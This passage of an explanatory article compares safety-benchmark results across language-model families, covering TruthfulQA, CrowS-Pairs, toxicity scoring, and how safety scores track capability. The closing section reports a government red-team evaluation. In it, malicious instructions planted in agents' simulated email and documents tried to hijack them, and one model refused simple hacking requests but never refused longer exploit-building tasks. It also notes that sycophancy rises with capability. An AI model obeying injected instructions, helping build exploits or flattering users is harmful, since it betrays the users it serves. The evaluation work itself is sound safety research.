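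A high score from a tiny model doesn't mean much, though. OPT-125M scores higher than LLaMA-33B but surely doesn't know more. Lin and colleagues found that no model they tested did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice task. A tiny model probably assigns probability to the answers almost regardless of their truth, so it scores near chance. A somewhat better model has learned the misconceptions and does worse.

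The two trends could then be parts of one curve, which falls while models learn popular errors and rises once they also learn the corrections. Falcon's scores fall and then rise. In the OPT, Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA families, the models with the lowest scores get 70% to 78% on HellaSwag. LLaMA-7B, the smallest LLaMA, is already in that range, so the family may have no model small enough to show the fall. But Qwen1.5's scores rise almost from the start, so the curve can't be the whole explanation.

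Training data may explain some of the rest. TruthfulQA appeared in September 2021, the same month as the latest news articles in OPT's training data, so OPT probably saw little or none of it. Touvron and colleagues give no dates for their GitHub and arXiv data, which could include the benchmark's files or the paper that introduced it. Qwen1.5 came out in 2024, when the questions had been online for over two years. These dates don't prove leakage, but leakage would be worth checking for before crediting either family with more truthful training data.

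The test may also be harder for OPT because of how its questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which produced 437 of the 817 questions. OPT copies GPT-3's design, so it may share more of GPT-3's errors than LLaMA does. The effect is probably limited, because the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models also got worse with size, even though nobody had filtered the questions against them.

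### TruthfulQA with written answers

In the main version of the test, the model writes an answer and a marker judges whether it is true. "No comment" counts as true, so evaluators also report the share of answers that are both true and informative. The share of LLaMA's answers judged true rises from 33% at 7B to 57% at 65B. Its multiple-choice scores follow the same trend, but they span 9 points instead of 24 and measure something different.

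Touvron and colleagues compare these scores with GPT-3's, which they took from an OpenAI paper. The 175B GPT-3 model gave true answers to 28% of the questions. Touvron and colleagues report no written-answer scores for OPT.

Another language model usually marks the answers. Lin and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 model to do this on about 22,000 marked answers, and it agreed with human judgments 90% to 96% of the time on models it had not seen in training. A 5% error rate would affect about 40 of the 817 answers. This could shift a model's score by up to 5 points if the errors all went the same way, which could happen if a model family's answers have an unusual style.

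The published results depend a lot on the evaluation setup. *Llama 2* (2023), also from Meta, retested the same LLaMA models. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model | In the LLaMA paper | In the Llama 2 paper |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 29 | 27.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 41 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 48 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 53 | 48.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | – | 50.2 |

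In the matched test, Llama-2-70B scores 1.5 points higher than the older model, which is within the range of chance for 817 questions. Comparing its score with the one in the first LLaMA paper would instead make it look about 3 points worse.

OpenAI later withdrew the GPT-3 models that the original marker relied on. *OLMo* (2024), the Allen Institute's paper on its first OLMo models, explains that this made exact replication infeasible, so the team trained two new markers on Llama 2. To compare OPT with LLaMA today, an evaluator has to generate both families' answers again and score them with one marker whose weights can be saved.

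### Stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs

CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they describe. An invented example is "The pensioner next door cannot use a smartphone" and "The student next door cannot use a smartphone". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so a model with no preference would score 50%.

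| | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 (175B) | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.6 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Race or color (516 pairs) | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.6 |
| Religion (105 pairs) | 79.0 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| Disability (60 pairs) | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Plain average of the nine categories | 70.9 | 69.8 | 71.3 |

Touvron and colleagues conclude that LLaMA compares slightly favorably with GPT-3 and OPT. Its lead over GPT-3 is 0.6 points, or nine pairs, and depends on the race category, which contains a third of the pairs. If every category counts equally, GPT-3 is the least biased of the three and LLaMA is almost level with OPT. The 10-point gap on disability amounts to only six pairs.

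The sizes don't match either, since the rivals have 2.7 times as many parameters as LLaMA-65B. OPT-66B would have been the natural opponent.

The measure can depend on the tokenizer. Touvron and colleagues compare the perplexity of the two sentences, and perplexity is normally computed from the average loss per token. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities, with a total loss of 44 nats on the pensioner sentence and 40 on the student sentence, so the student sentence is more probable under both. The student sentence has 10 tokens for each model, a loss of 4.0 per token. One tokenizer keeps "pensioner" whole, so the pensioner sentence has a loss of 44 / 10 = 4.4 per token and that model passes. The other splits the word into three tokens, which lowers the loss per token to 44 / 12 = 3.7, and that model counts as biased.

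Comparing total log-likelihoods removes this problem, but a sentence about a rarely mentioned group still has a lower probability whatever it says about the group. An evaluator can reduce that effect by adding up the log-likelihoods of only the words after the one that differs. In the example, this measures how probable the model considers "next door cannot use a smartphone" after "pensioner" and after "student".

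Zhang and colleagues suspect that Reddit threads, a main source of OPT's training data, taught it more stereotypes. However, OPT-175B chose the stereotype slightly less often than GPT-3 on a second test, StereoSet (59.9% against 60.8%), which complicates this explanation. They averaged the StereoSet loss per token, while other developers had averaged it per character. This matters little when comparing OPT with GPT-3, because they share a tokenizer, but it would matter for LLaMA.

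### Toxicity and the scoring service

RealToxicityPrompts has about 100,000 sentence openings for a model to complete. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, rates each completion from 0 (not toxic) to 1. Both Meta papers used this benchmark, but in different ways.

| | OPT | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 drawn at random | all 100,000 |
| Completions per prompt | 25, each of 20 tokens | 1 |
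| Choice of tokens | random, with a top-p of 0.9 | always the most probable |
| Reported result | average, grouped by how toxic the prompt was | one average, with and without a request to be polite |

Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B wrote toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM did. LLaMA's average toxicity scores range from about 0.10 to 0.13 when the prompt does not ask for a polite response. The two results cannot be compared directly, and Touvron and colleagues say that differences in method and scoring date make such comparisons difficult.

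The date matters because Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing every change. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that rated the benchmark's prompts again with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Using the later version also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test. Retraining would affect OPT's results in two ways, because both the completions' scores and the grouping of the prompts depend on the ratings.

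Hartmann and colleagues also point out that some developers use Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. If the same service then rates the trained model, that family has an advantage, because its training data left out text the service rates as toxic, including text it rates wrongly. Early versions of Perspective, for instance, rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to reproduce these scores after that. A new comparison should use one fixed version of a downloadable classifier to rate the text that OPT and LLaMA generate from the same prompts with the same sampling settings.

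Touvron and colleagues observed that toxicity increases with model size, as earlier work had found. DeepMind's Chinchilla and its much larger Gopher were an exception, showing no difference in toxicity. Since Gopher is the weaker model despite its size, Touvron and colleagues suggest that toxicity may increase with size only within a model family. Their evidence for this is weak. The table lists their scores beside those from *Llama 2* on ToxiGen, a different toxicity test scored as the percentage of toxic answers.

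| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | With a polite request | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.106 | 0.081 | 23.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.104 | 0.095 | 23.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.107 | 0.087 | 22.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.128 | 0.141 | 21.8 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the increase comes almost entirely from the 65B model. On ToxiGen, the same models become slightly less toxic with size, while Falcon's toxicity rises from 14.5% at 7B to 23.4% at 40B and Llama 2's has no clear trend. Whether toxicity grows with size seems to depend on both the test and the model family.

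### Safety scores that follow capability

A family can get a better safety score simply because its models are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They tested 26 instruction-tuned models on 12 ability benchmarks and used the first principal component of the scores as a capability score, as Ruan and colleagues did. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with all safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

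| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding misconceptions | 0.81 |
| WinoGender | working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.76 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | preferring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

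For comparison, the average correlation between two ability benchmarks was 0.68. TruthfulQA therefore behaved much like another ability test for these models, while more capable models were more sycophantic. A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, and CrowS-Pairs may have one partly because its scores are noisy.

The correlation also depends on which families are in the sample. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 for TruthfulQA among their 27 base models. In Ruan and colleagues' scores, the rank correlation between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag is about −0.9 across seven OPT sizes and exactly 1 across the four LLaMA sizes, a difference that an average over many families would hide.

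On WinoGender, rising ability can be mistaken for falling bias. LLaMA's accuracy rises from 66.0% at 7B to 77.5% at 65B, but bias shows up in the sentences where the pronoun doesn't match the usual gender of the occupation it refers to. Among sentences with "he", "him" or "his", LLaMA-7B is 5.8 points less accurate on the mismatched ones than on the full set, and LLaMA-65B is 8.8 points less accurate. The difference between these gaps amounts to only a few sentences, but it gives no sign that the larger model is less biased.

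One remedy is to compare models of similar capability. OPT-66B and LLaMA-7B have similar scores on both HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, so LLaMA's TruthfulQA lead over OPT at equal size could come entirely from its greater capability. By contrast, Qwen1.5-7B scores 7.7 points higher on TruthfulQA than LLaMA-65B with about the same MMLU score, so capability as measured by MMLU doesn't explain that gap.

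### Safeguards in newer families

Recent government evaluations focus on whether models refuse dangerous requests and resist manipulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that open-weight Chinese model with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several closed American models.

CAISI ran GLM and DeepSeek on its own servers with downloaded weights. It used the 8-bit version of GLM, which Z.ai appears to serve, with Z.ai's recommended settings. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out faults in the setup. It accessed the American models through their developers' services.

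In one test of the models as agents, CAISI put malicious instructions into their simulated email, calendars and documents. For each model, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of cases and measured its success on another, so every model faced an attack suited to its weaknesses and chosen by the same rules. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system kept developing new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American ones. This second result covers only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

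Refusals depended on how the request was worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models and much more often than the American ones.

The Chinese models are better matched with each other than with the American ones, because CAISI tested all of the Chinese models without added safeguards, as someone running the weights would. The American models had their developers' filters on, so their results reflect the model and its filters together. Those results are useful for judging the products people use, but they don't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also notes that releasing weights leaves developers with fewer safeguards. CAISI adds that users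 can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, so its prompt-based tests give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. In NIST's announcement, the Commerce Secretary called the result clear evidence that "American AI dominates". This political framing is a good reason to check which safeguards were active before attributing a gap to model family, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.
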